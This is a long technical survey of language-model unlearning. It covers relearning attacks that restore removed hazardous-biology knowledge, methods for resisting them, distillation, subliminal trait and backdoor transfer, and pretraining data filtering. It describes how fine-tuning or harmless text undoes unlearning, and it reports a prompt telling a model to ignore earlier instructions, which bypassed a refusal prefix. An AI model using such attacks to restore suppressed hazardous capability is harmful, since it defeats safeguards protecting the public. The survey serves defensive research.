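The 88% slightly overstates the recovery because guessing earns some marks. If an original model scores 65% and guessing scores 25%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of 57%, which is still about 80% of the way from guessing back to the original. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the material to be kept fell to 25%, retraining brought back most of the dates.

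Two unlearning methods came close to true removal on one group of facts, the random birthdays of invented people. Deeb and Roger taught the model these facts by fine-tuning before they unlearned them. Gradient difference and training on wrong answers then held the recovery rate below 35%, while a model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining. RMU did not achieve this even on the invented facts. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, which would fit Feng and colleagues' finding that early exposure makes a skill last. They tested only one such dataset, but the result is a reason to be cautious about any unlearning method that has been tried only on invented facts.

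The test needs independent facts, so it cannot show whether a model has lost a skill such as programming. Failure to recover any facts would not prove removal either, because each fact might be hidden in a separate place in the model. Deeb and Roger did check the test on one hard case. They froze the layers that held people's birthdays, so that the information stayed in the model, and trained the other layers to hide some of the birthdays but not others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83%.

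How much this matters depends on who can change the weights. Anyone can fine-tune an openly released model, but Li and colleagues proposed unlearning mainly for models that companies keep on their own servers, where most users can only ask questions. Questions alone may still carry some risk. In November 2026, Microsoft Research published a study of using them to recover unlearned content.

### Recovery from harmless text

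Deeb and Roger retrained their models on facts from the forgotten material, but content can also return when the new training data contains none of it. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) showed this in image classifiers. After unlearning, accuracy on the forgotten images was around 50%. Fine-tuning on only the retained images raised it to nearly 100%. A classifier trained from scratch without the forgotten images stayed at 50% after the same fine-tuning, so the retained images could not have taught the model the missing answers.

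Hu and colleagues made a language model unlearn a passage from a Harry Potter novel, then fine-tuned it on general descriptions of the characters, after which it reproduced the passage. A later benchmark called BLUR appeared to show that more unlearned material returns when the new text is closer to it in topic. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in that comparison. The sets of text differed in size, so the models trained on them for different numbers of steps. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and recorded the best score along the way, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In the Harry Potter case, meaningless Latin filler brought back about as much as text about the characters did.

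Yoon and colleagues propose that shared sentence structure matters more than shared subject. They measure it by counting edits:

Sim(s₁, s₂) = 1 − d(s₁, s₂) / max(|s₁|, |s₂|)

where d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one string into the other and |s| is the length of a string. "Cat" becomes "cart" with one insertion, so their similarity is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75.

The main experiment used a model that had learned the biographies of 200 invented authors. The researchers made it unlearn ten of them, then tested whether it could still give an author's full name from a place and date of birth. One fine-tuning set contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born, and had an average similarity of 0.23 to the test questions. A second set asked for full names in the same wording as the test, but for authors the model was supposed to remember,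 and its similarity was 0.45. After 50 steps of gradient ascent to unlearn the biographies, fine-tuning on the first set brought back none of the forgotten names, even though its questions contained them. Fine-tuning on the second set brought them back within a few steps. The pattern was the same for two other unlearning methods, NPO and SCRUB.

This happens because unlearning suppresses the wording that the answers share more than the individual names. An answer such as "The full name of the author is" followed by a name consists mostly of shared wording. Lowering the probability of the whole answer suppresses that wording in every example, but each name in only a few. Yoon and colleagues found that the loss on the shared wording grew faster than the loss on the names as unlearning went on. The model had largely lost the ability to begin the sentence, but had lost the name less completely.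 Training on the same sentence with other names restored the shared wording, and the model could then produce the forgotten name again.

This suggests that a simple fix is to paraphrase the forget set in many ways before unlearning, so that there is less shared wording to suppress. With the paraphrased set, the losses on wording and names stayed about level. After 50 steps of unlearning, fine-tuning on the similarly worded questions no longer brought any names back. The model also needed fewer steps to forget, so it lost less of what it should have kept. Its average score on the remaining authors was 0.31, compared with 0.16 for the original set.

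The evidence that shared wording explains the effect is strongest in this invented setting. Even here, questions that ask for a name have a similar task as well as similar phrasing, so the experiment does not fully separate the two. The invented authors' biographies were also learned by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found such facts easier to erase. For WMDP, the three sets of text in the BLUR comparison had similarities of 0.22, 0.21 and 0.18 to the test material, a narrow range on which to base an explanation. If Latin filler can restore knowledge of a novel, some of the effect may require very little resemblance of any kind.

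### How fast the knowledge returns in 2026

The most recent figures come from *Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, November 2026). Das and Roy applied four unlearning methods to Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, then fine-tuned the resulting models with LoRA on a small set of WMDP-Bio examples held back from unlearning. The original model scored 64.8%. The table shows accuracy in per cent during fine-tuning.

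| Method | Before fine-tuning | 10 steps | 25 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 38.9 | 52.4 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 64.5 |
| Gradient difference | 40.7 | 49.8 | 58.2 | 62.1 | 64.1 |
| Representation-based | 42.3 | 48.2 | 55.6 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| LOCUS (Das and Roy's own) | 37.8 | 40.1 | 44.5 | 51.2 | 58.4 |

After unlearning by gradient ascent, the model regained 85% of its lost accuracy within 25 training steps and almost all of it by 100. After LOCUS, it regained only a quarter in 25 steps and took about 50 steps to reach the level it had reached in 10 after gradient ascent. By 100 steps, though, it had regained three quarters. Das and Roy describe this as slower recovery rather than deletion. Two other models, with about 4 billion weights each, showed the same pattern.

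LOCUS tries to change only the parts of the model that carry the hazardous knowledge. It pairs each hazardous prompt with a harmless one on the same topic and swaps the internal activity between them, one component at a time, to see which components affect the answer. Within those components, it finds the directions in which the paired activities differ, excludes any that the model also uses for ordinary text, and removes the rest from the weights. A final round of training raises the loss on hazardous text, with each step adjusted to avoid directions that matter for general performance. The main benefit of this selectivity is that the model keeps more of its general performance. Qwen3-8B retained 95.8% under LOCUS, compared with 87.4% under gradient ascent.

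Das and Roy also trained probes on the internal activity of the unlearned models. The probes picked the right answer about two thirds of the time after gradient ascent, but only about 31.5% of the time after LOCUS, not far above guessing. Das and Roy took this as evidence that LOCUS erases the knowledge inside the model. Their own fine-tuning results count against that conclusion, since the same model was back at 58.4% after 100 steps of fine-tuning. As in Kaleem's experiments with invented birth cities, a probe's failure to find knowledge is weak evidence that the model has lost it.

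It is harder to tell how much of the recovery was old knowledge and how much was new learning. Das and Roy did not compare their results with a never-trained model. Unlike Deeb and Roger, they also did not choose fine-tuning examples that were independent of the test questions, so some of the gain may have come from related facts in the examples. Unlearning was also incomplete before fine-tuning, since all four methods left accuracy well above 25%. The comparison between methods is more reliable than any single figure in the table, because every model received the same fine-tuning.

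### One inhibitor or several

In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) suggest that a little training can undo so much unlearning because unlearning adds a single mechanism, an inhibitor, that suppresses everything in the forget set at once. Training on any part of the set would weaken the inhibitor and so bring back the rest as well. The inhibitor resembles the wrapper that Jain and colleagues found in small models, where deleting a few neurons restored an old way of counting.

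If unlearning is easy to reverse because it relies on one shared inhibitor, several separate inhibitors should make it harder to reverse. Qian and colleagues therefore divide the forget set into parts, say A, B and C, and unlearn them in stages. They first unlearn A while training the model to keep B and C, which forces it to develop an inhibitor for A alone. They then unlearn A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearn all three. Later retraining on C should weaken the inhibitor from the last stage but leave the earlier ones in place.

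In tests on Zephyr-7B with WMDP, retraining on C after ordinary RMU raised accuracy on A to 43%. After layered RMU, accuracy on A reached only 26%, about what guessing would give. This protection worked in only one direction. Retraining on A brought accuracy on C to 50% with layered RMU and 45% with ordinary RMU, so an attacker with material from A would do slightly better against the layered model. With a simplified relative of NPO, layering gave weaker protection but in both directions.

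The repair also depends on how the attacker trains. When Qian and colleagues retrained on plain text about C instead of questions, accuracy on A under layered RMU rose to 36%, which is below the 50% under ordinary RMU but no longer near guessing. The method needs careful tuning at each stage, and it quickly gets harder as the forget set is split into more parts, because the model has to distinguish each part from every other. The results fit the idea of separate inhibitors, but in the language models, Qian and colleagues infer the inhibitors from changes in accuracy and do not identify them inside the network.

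### Small changes to the weights

Another explanation is that unlearning barely changes the model's weights. Siddiqui and colleagues found two measurements on the weights that predict how well an image classifier resists relearning. One is the L₂ distance between the original weights w and the unlearned weights v, √Σ(wᵢ − vᵢ)². The other is whether the two models are linearly connected, meaning that no model on the straight line between their weights performs badly. An unlearned model that is close to the original and linearly connected to it can easily relearn what was removed.

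The repair is therefore to train the model to forget while pushing its weights away from where they started. Siddiqui and colleagues report that methods built on this idea resist relearning better than earlier ones. They tested the methods on image classifiers that had to forget particular training images, so it is unclear whether the approach would work for a whole domain of knowledge in a language model, where large changes to the weights could do more harm.

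The distance between the weights is unlikely to fully explain how fast a language model relearns removed knowledge, and where the weights change may matter more than how much. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the size of the weight change was a poor guide to how much a model forgets. LOCUS suggests the same is true of relearning. It edits only selected components, yet the removed knowledge returned more slowly than after gradient ascent, which can change the entire model. This evidence is only suggestive, because Das and Roy did not measure the distance between the weights.

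### Directions that unlearning leaves untouched

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which it varied most. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest. Unlearning by gradient ascent changed the activity mainly along the dominant components and left the minor ones almost unchanged. After the model was retrained on part of the forgotten material, the changes along the dominant components often reversed by more than 90%, while those along the minor components reversed much less.

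A simplified mathematical model of training leads to the same result. If σₖ² is the variance of the activity along component k, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant, the share of the change that retraining reverses is

recovery(k) ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σₖ² · T)

When c·σₖ²·T reaches 3 for a dominant component, its recovery is 1 − e⁻³, or 95%. After the same number of steps, a minor component with a hundredth of the variance has a value of 0.03 and a recovery of only 3%. Dominant components recover faster because many passages share them, so training on almost any of those passages pushes the activity back in the same direction. The formula assumes that the network responds nearly linearly to small changes in its weights, which is only an approximation for real training.

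Xiao and colleagues therefore remove the dominant components from the activity before they compute the unlearning loss, so that the loss acts mainly on the minor ones. They call this minor component unlearning, or MCU. They combined it with an earlier technique, CIR, which removes dominant directions from each gradient step. The unlearning loss, called MLP Breaking, pushes the output of certain layers to be perpendicular to their original output. The table shows accuracy in per cent on WMDP-Bio, divided into T and V as in Deeb and Roger's work. The original model scored 64.0% on WMDP-Bio and 65.1% on MMLU.

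| Method | After unlearning | After retraining on T | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 25.9 | 66.7 | 51.9 |
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 45.5 |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 | 58.8 | 58.7 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 | 64.8 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.5 |

NPO and RMU look about as good as the repaired method when accuracy is measured just after unlearning. After retraining, the model treated with NPO had regained all the removed knowledge, while the best repaired version stayed close to chance accuracy and kept nearly all of its general knowledge. Most of this improvement came from CIR, which on its own cut accuracy after retraining from 58.8% to 29.7%. Adding MCU cut it by another 3.3 points. MCU had a larger effect when added to RMU with CIR, lowering accuracy after retraining from 47.6% to 39.5%, though that is still a substantial recovery.

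MCU also depends on removing the average activity along with the dominant components. When Xiao and colleagues left the average in, accuracy after retraining rose to 35.4%, which is worse than without MCU at all. They then tried a harsher attack that trains the unlearned model to imitate the original's internal activity on T. Accuracy stayed at 28.0% with the best version, compared with 64.7% for gradient ascent. This attack requires the original model, and anyone who has that would have no need to attack the unlearned one, so the test is useful for finding remaining traces but doesn't represent a likely misuse.

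These are the strongest results so far for keeping the old weights and editing them. Lee and colleagues instead train a new network to reproduce the unlearned model's answers. An accuracy of 26.4% after retraining means this test recovered almost nothing, but another test might recover more. RMU models, for example, withstand probes, but Deeb and Roger's retraining restored most of what the models had lost. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tried prompts designed to get around the unlearning. They also lacked a model that had never read the material, which is one reason to compare methods such as RMU with leaving the text out of pretraining.

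## Copying an unlearned model's answers into a new network

RMU and the gradient methods try to remove unwanted knowledge by editing a trained model's weights. The ideal result is usually a model whose outputs match those of a model that never had the knowledge. In June 2025, Lee and colleagues tested such a model and found that it still relearned the knowledge quickly.

### Same outputs, different weights

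Lee and colleagues trained a language model with 100 million weights on 2 billion tokens, half English and half Korean. They trained another model of the same design, the oracle, only on English. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's probabilities for every next token, on both Korean and English text. Training one model to reproduce another's outputs is called distillation, and here the bilingual model is the student and the oracle is the teacher. For comparison, they also trained a second student, starting from random weights, to match the same oracle.

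The loss was KL(oracle‖student), the same Kullback–Leibler divergence that Shenfeld and colleagues used to measure how far fine-tuning moves a model. Suppose 100 tokens could come next in a Korean sentence. The oracle cannot read Korean and gives each of them a probability of 1%. The bilingual student gives the right token 60% and splits the other 40% equally among the rest, so the divergence is about 0.86. To bring the divergence to zero, the student has to lower the right token's probability to 1%.

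Both students got close to zero, so their answers on this kind of text were almost the same as the oracle's. Lee and colleagues then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens. They tried ten learning rates and recorded the best result an attacker could have achieved at each point in training. The student that had once known Korean recovered it quickly, while the student that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle.

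The outputs matched and the Korean training was the same, so the difference must come from the weights. The second student rules out the possibility that distillation itself makes Korean easier to learn. As in the Morse example, the gradients shrink once the outputs are right, and whatever remains of the old structure stays in place.

A parallel experiment used a model with 300 million weights that had learned all four arithmetic operations from equations and short word problems mixed with English text. Its oracle had learned only addition and subtraction. Again, the unlearned model recovered much faster than the other two models. The retraining brought even the oracle to about 50% accuracy on multiplication and division.

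### Unlearn first, then distil

A developer who already had an oracle could release it. Unlearn-and-distil replaces the oracle with an ordinary unlearned model, which takes little compute to make, and trains a new network with random starting weights to imitate that model.

Lee and colleagues tried three kinds of teacher, made with gradient difference, RMU and a method called MaxEnt. MaxEnt trains the model to give all tokens the same probability whenever it reads the forget set. In the bilingual model, 100 steps of MaxEnt raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, close to the 12.5 that results from giving equal probability to each of the tokenizer's roughly 256,000 tokens. The loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. The new network then learned from this teacher on the whole pretraining collection, including the Korean text. The teacher's probabilities on that text were nearly uniform,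 so the new network could learn very little Korean from them.

The students relearned more slowly than their teachers in every case, and some were almost as slow as the oracle. The method also needs far fewer labels than data filtering, which requires a decision about every document. The text labeled for unlearning was less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. A developer can also test the teacher, and redo the unlearning if necessary, before training the student.

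The teacher's quality limits the student's, though. In arithmetic, a teacher unlearned with MaxEnt kept 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. A teacher unlearned with RMU kept 62% and 6.8%, and its student relearned noticeably faster.

Lee and colleagues also describe a preliminary experiment that failed. They made a small model unlearn how to write children's stories involving trees and distilled it into a new network, but the new network still relearned the tree stories easily. One possible reason is that a teacher's predictions on harmless text can still contain information about the topic it no longer writes about. After "the bird flew up into the", for example, a model may still give "tree" a fair probability. Korean is easier to remove, since Korean and English passages have so little in common. Hazardous biology may be more like the tree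 stories, because it overlaps with ordinary biology.

These tests all used retraining, but *DUET* (2026) used prompts to attack a distilled model. The teacher had a prefix that made it withhold answers about Harry Potter. When a further prompt told the teacher to ignore earlier instructions, its score on the Harry Potter questions rose from 4.5 to 37.6, almost the original model's 40. The student's score rose only from 6.0 to 7.3. Distillation had made the refusal hard to bypass with a prompt, but prompting cannot show whether the knowledge was still in the student's weights.

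### Damaging the old network instead of replacing it

Unlearn-and-distil costs about as much as pretraining a model again. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (unlearn, noise, distil on outputs), in which the student starts as a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

θ(perturbed) = (1 − α) · θ(suppressed) + α · β · N

Here θ(suppressed) is the weights after unlearning, and N is a set of random weights like those a new network starts with. The mixing coefficient α, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of damage, and β sets the scale of the noise. For a weight of 0.50, a random value of 0.20 and β = 0.1, the new weight is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.404 at α = 0.2, and 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.212 at α = 0.6. With β this small, the damage mostly shrinks every weight towards zero. If α and β are both 1, the new weights equal N and keep nothing from the old network.

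Distillation then repairs the student until it regains at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain domain, or has been trained on all the pretraining data once. Lee and colleagues found that more damage made relearning slower and the repair longer. An α of 0.2 was enough to help for Korean, while arithmetic needed 0.55 or more. The value of β made much less difference.

At its strongest, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using what Lee and colleagues report as 60–80% of the compute. Closing half the robustness gap between the unlearned model and the filtered model took around 30%. These percentages count training steps, but a distillation step takes more computation than an ordinary one because the teacher also has to process the text. By the usual rule of thumb, the backward pass of a training step takes twice as much computation as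 the forward pass, so a teacher of the same size adds about a third. On that estimate, 60–80% of the steps takes 80–107% of the computation, so the saving in labels is more certain than the saving in compute.

The test on hazardous knowledge was less successful. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion weights, after unlearning with MaxEnt or RMU. They set α to 0.25 and β to 0, which multiplies every weight by 0.75. The treated models relearned the biology and computer-security parts of WMDP more slowly than models that had only undergone unlearning. But their MMLU scores were 4.88% lower on average, and other methods balanced robustness and general ability about as well.

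The damage could not be increased further because the models did not recover from it. The original model scored 55% on MMLU. After repair, accuracy was 49% at α = 0.25 and 37% at 0.35. At 0.6 it was 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-choice questions.

Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little repair. They distilled on 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the 2 trillion used in Gemma's pretraining. In the small experiments, recovering from α = 0.6 took about 20% of the pretraining data for arithmetic and 35% for language. If the same shares held for Gemma, the repair would need 400 to 700 billion tokens, more than a thousand times as many as they used. A large developer could afford that, particularly one that already distils its models to make them cheaper to run, but it is unknown whether the repair would work.

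### What else passes from teacher to student

The case for a new network assumes that a student model learns only the behaviour visible in its teacher's answers. Research on subliminal learning complicates this. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues, in which a prompt told the teacher that it was obsessed with cats, and the teacher then continued sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned only on those numbers sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal.

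Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models with independent starting weights, and a short calculation shows why a shared start could matter. Suppose teacher and student both begin at the weights θ₀, and acquiring the trait moves the teacher's weights by a small amount d. If J is the table of how strongly each output depends on each weight, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about Jd. One gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by ηJᵀJd, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

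d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖²

which cannot be negative. Imitating any of the teacher's outputs, even numbers, therefore tends to pull the student towards the teacher's weights and whatever else comes with them. A student that starts elsewhere has a different J, and the guarantee no longer holds. Bruce Lee, the first author of the distillation work, has offered this as a complementary explanation of why unlearn-and-distil needs a fresh start.

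Starting from the same model helps a teacher's trait pass to a student, but it isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small open models called Pythia. They gave teachers a preference for an animal, then trained students on numbers the teachers generated. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of the students had a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of pretraining data, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points, though one student gained 61.1. Tang and colleagues also found transfer between models of different sizes and designs. Transfer occurred without LoRA too, contrary to the earlier study's title.

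Unlearn-and-distil trains the student on the teacher's full probabilities, which carry more information than lists of numbers. When Tang and colleagues trained students on such probabilities, the preference also passed between models with different starting weights, and pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. The teachers gave animal names slightly higher probabilities even in text without animals, and the students could learn from this directly, which explains much of the transfer. In one test between Pythia models of two sizes, removing animal names from the loss eliminated nearly all of it. So starting from new weights probably protects the student only if unlearning has removed the unwanted learning from the teacher's probabilities, including the small ones.

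None of Tang and colleagues' students started from random weights, and a preference for bears is much simpler to pass on than a language. The relearning curves for Korean are better evidence, and they show that little of the language was passed on. But a result for one hidden property may not hold for another. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) found that students' scores on a hard science benchmark improved after training on number sequences from a teacher that had been trained on that benchmark. Backdoors that made a teacher refuse passed to students only weakly through the teacher's text, but substantially more through its probabilities.

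### Can robust unlearning be cheap?

Lee has since drawn a broader conclusion, that unlearning which is robust and takes little compute may be impossible in today's dense networks. Training builds whatever structure helps prediction, and the same weights end up serving many abilities, so what people regard as one capability isn't a separate part that someone could cut out. Removing it means reorganising the structure it shares with everything else, which takes more compute the more structure has to change. Methods that avoid this work leave the structure in place, and a little fine-tuning reconnects it. Lee thinks robust removal requires heavy damage to the network, but that damage alone isn't enough, since the developer still has to repair the model and check that the capability stays away. Lee makes an exception for models designed for removal from the start, for example by gradient routing,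 which confines a subject to chosen weights during pretraining.

The matching experiment supports only part of this. It shows that training on outputs can leave a capability intact even when the outputs are right, but it did not test a method that chooses where in the weights to make changes. The setting was also unusual. The models had at most 300 million weights, and Korean made up half of the bilingual model's training, a far larger share than hazardous biology would have in a commercial model. No replication of unlearn-and-distil on a much larger model seems to have appeared by December 2026.

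Lee acknowledges having no formal argument, and the closest theorems address different questions. Yu and colleagues' proof about training order covers gradient ascent and doesn't establish a minimum amount of compute for every method. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) shows that a method given only the model and the forget data cannot in general make the model forget that data and keep the model useful, unless the model has memorised enough of its other training data. Most practical methods avoid this limit by using retain data.

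A theorem about image generators comes closer to Lee's picture of shared structure. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026), ε measures how far a method falls short of perfect erasure, γ is the harm to neighbouring concepts, κ is the degree to which the concepts are entangled and L is a constant. The result is

γ ≥ κ · (1 − ε) / L

If κ/L is 0.2, the damage to the neighbours is at least 0.2 for perfect erasure (ε = 0) and at least 0.1 for erasure with ε = 0.5. This limits how cleanly a method can erase something, and the limit has no term for computing time.

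In the most direct reply to Lee, an experimental paper called *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) argue that unlearning after training can be robust if it avoids the directions in which an attacker's fine-tuning will move the weights. Like Xiao and colleagues, they avoid the dominant directions. RepSelect computes the gradient on the forget set, finds its 512 strongest components and scales each one down in proportion to its strength, so that a component ten times as strong as the weakest of the 512 keeps a tenth of its size. It then updates the weights once. A run takes 5 to 20 minutes on models with 8 to 16 billion weights, and MMLU accuracy stays within 1–2% of the original.

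In Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of recalling the answers to held-out WMDP-Bio questions was 0.017 after this treatment and only 0.033 after ten rounds of fine-tuning on related material. Across three models and five datasets, RepSelect's reduction, measured after fine-tuning, was 4 to 40 times as large as that of the best of five older methods. The effect on tendencies was weaker. Sondej and colleagues report that the per-token probability of harmful answers about animal abuse fell by 13%. They point out that this makes a 50-token answer about a thousand times less likely, but that figure applies to one exact wording, and a model can give harmful advice in many others.

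The minor-component method of Xiao and colleagues, which also held up under retraining, is a second challenge. They compared versions with and without the method that had initially forgotten the same amount, and the version with it recovered less of what it had forgotten.

Both results count against the strong form of Lee's claim, that no method that takes little compute will work. A narrower form could still be true, because neither study compared its models with one never trained on the material being removed, and Sondej and colleagues' attack was much milder than Lee's. It used 282 short texts, while Lee and colleagues used 8 million tokens of Korean. Sondej and colleagues had also tuned every method against the same attack they used to test it. A fairer test would be to apply RepSelect to a bilingual model like Lee's, retrain it on the 8 million tokens and see whether it learns Korean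 any faster than the oracle.

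## Leaving medical and biological text out of pretraining

The most important comparison for a study of unlearning is a model that was never trained on the unwanted material, but studies usually lack one. Developers can produce one through data filtering, which removes chosen material before pretraining begins. Testing this model shows directly what a model can do without that material. Fine-tuning it on the missing subject then shows how easily someone can put the ability back.

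### Filtering whole documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to lack the knowledge that WMDP-Bio tests. A language model first drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. The filter flagged any training document that contained two or more of these terms, which came to 8.4% of the main pretraining collection. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones in the training data. The whole pipeline used less than 1% as much computation as training.

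The strong version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every suspect document. The weak version used the classifier only for the last 50 billion tokens of training, where it reduced removals from 9.4% to 5.0% of documents. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text more than once, so that all models trained on the same number of tokens.

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, far above the 25% expected from guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a version that hides the options from the model and compares the probability it assigns to each answer. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on that version. On the multiple-choice version they scored above guessing and slightly above models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training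 method that uses LoRA to scramble the internal activity that hazardous text produces. The filtered models showed no measurable loss of general abilities.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to train the knowledge back in by fine-tuning each model on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology papers, in about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as the models with post-training safeguards did. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking, one of those safeguards, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. Harmless text can bring back knowledge that a safeguard has hidden, as Siddiqui and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues also found, but the filtered models apparently had little to bring back.

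O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with false content, then mixed the results into the last phase of training. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that text that sounded like biology helped the models exploit the remaining shortcuts in the test.

An Anthropic study from the same month, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), found a smaller effect. Filtering out text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on general knowledge, code or prose. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing and the filtered model lost 2.9 of those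 points. With a starting score that low, the experiment is a weak test of filtering. Chen and colleagues left resistance to fine-tuning for later work.

### Filtering single tokens

Medical facts often appear in documents about other subjects. In the web text that Rathi and Radford used, only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. In the documents that their classifier flagged as medical, about half of the tokens were not medical. A filter that removes whole documents therefore misses some medical text and discards a lot of non-medical text.

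Rathi and Radford labeled individual tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They found 600 features related to medicine in an existing Google model. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it was next to a medical token and activated one. They then trained a small classifier on these labels, which needed little compute, and ran it over the whole pretraining dataset.

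The researchers tried two ways of filtering individual medical tokens. With masking, the model still reads the tokens but is never trained to predict them. With removal, a placeholder also replaces each token, so the model can't read it either. The researchers trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and compared them with unfiltered models on medical papers. For the largest model, removal hurt performance on these papers as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training computation would have, compared with about 30-fold for filtering out whole documents.

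After token filtering, the 1.8-billion-weight models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the model trained with masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

The 7,000 comes from the way loss falls as computation grows. For unfiltered models the relation is roughly

L = k · C^(−α)

where L is the loss on medical text, C is the computation used in pretraining, and k and α are constants fitted to the measurements. Rathi and Radford take the filtered model's medical loss, find the computation at which an unfiltered model would have the same loss, and compare that with what the filtered model actually used. Because α is small, a moderate difference in loss becomes a huge ratio. If α were 0.1, a loss 2.4 times as high would be enough, since 2.4 is about 7,000^0.1.

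It helps to turn the ratio into a model size. These models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, so computation grows with the square of the number of weights. The square root of 7,000 is about 84. On medical text, then, the filtered model with 1.8 billion weights does about as well as an unfiltered one with 22 million. (The smallest model in the comparison had 61 million, so the figure seems to depend on extending the fitted line past the measurements.)

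The filtered model still has 1.8 billion weights and has learned grammar, chemistry and a good deal of biology, so fine-tuning only has to supply the missing medicine, from text that contains little else. This is why the model can relearn medicine with little training despite a 7,000-fold slowdown. The slowdown measures how little medicine it learned from its general training data, rather than how fast a capable model learns medicine from medical papers. Marosi and Antal's chess models showed the same pattern on a smaller scale, learning a withheld skill faster the better they were at the rest of the game.

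Some of the high loss may also come from unfamiliar vocabulary. A model that has never had to predict a medical term gives it a very low probability, and a few training steps can correct that without teaching the model any medicine. The poor answers to questions are better evidence that the knowledge itself was missing.

When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical papers, the advantage of filtering was far less than 7,000-fold. To match the unfiltered model's loss, the model trained with removal needed 13 times as many tokens as an unfiltered model treated with RMU. The model trained with masking needed 3 times as many, and the one trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many.

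### Training against medicine during pretraining

Text that a filter removes can still be useful as a negative example. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) removed the most medical documents from a web collection, up to 20% of its tokens, and pretrained models on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of the removed text, to lower the probability the model assigned to that text. This added about 2% to the computation.

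They then counted how many tokens of medical papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, it took to bring each model to an unfiltered model's loss on PubMed. At 1 billion weights, it took 2.09 million tokens with suppression and 0.10 million after filtering alone, a ratio of about 20. The ratio was 3 at 113 million weights, 4 at 224 million and 13.5 at 521 million.

If the filtered model is used as a substitute for the never-trained one, the relearning ratio R is about 20. A lack of knowledge alone cannot explain a value so far above 1, so fine-tuning presumably has to undo something the suppression added to the model. Chundawat and colleagues interpret very high ratios as a sign of tampering, which was deliberate in this case.

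Suppression made relearning much harder when it was applied during pretraining than when it was applied afterward. In the 521-million-weight model, Glarou and Jaggi also applied gradient ascent to the same documents after pretraining, with an extra term to protect general performance. This increased the training needed to relearn the material by 6% over filtering alone, whereas suppression during pretraining increased it more than thirteenfold. They do not know why. One possibility is that ordinary training between the suppression steps repairs general abilities but leaves medicine impaired, so the whole model develops with that gap in place.

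Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model that had already been trained on filtered data. Their result for RMU also looks weak, at 0.15 million tokens for the largest model, but it measures only what RMU adds to filtering, about 50%. It does not show how RMU would compare with filtering on a model that had learned medicine normally.

### Giving a subject its own weights

Filtering and suppression both depend on finding the unwanted text. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a method that can still work when some of that text is missed. The model trains on all the data, but text identified as being on the unwanted subject is allowed to change only certain weights, which the developer deletes after training.

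To do this, the method blocks gradients in chosen places. If a is the output of a layer, the layer passes on

m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

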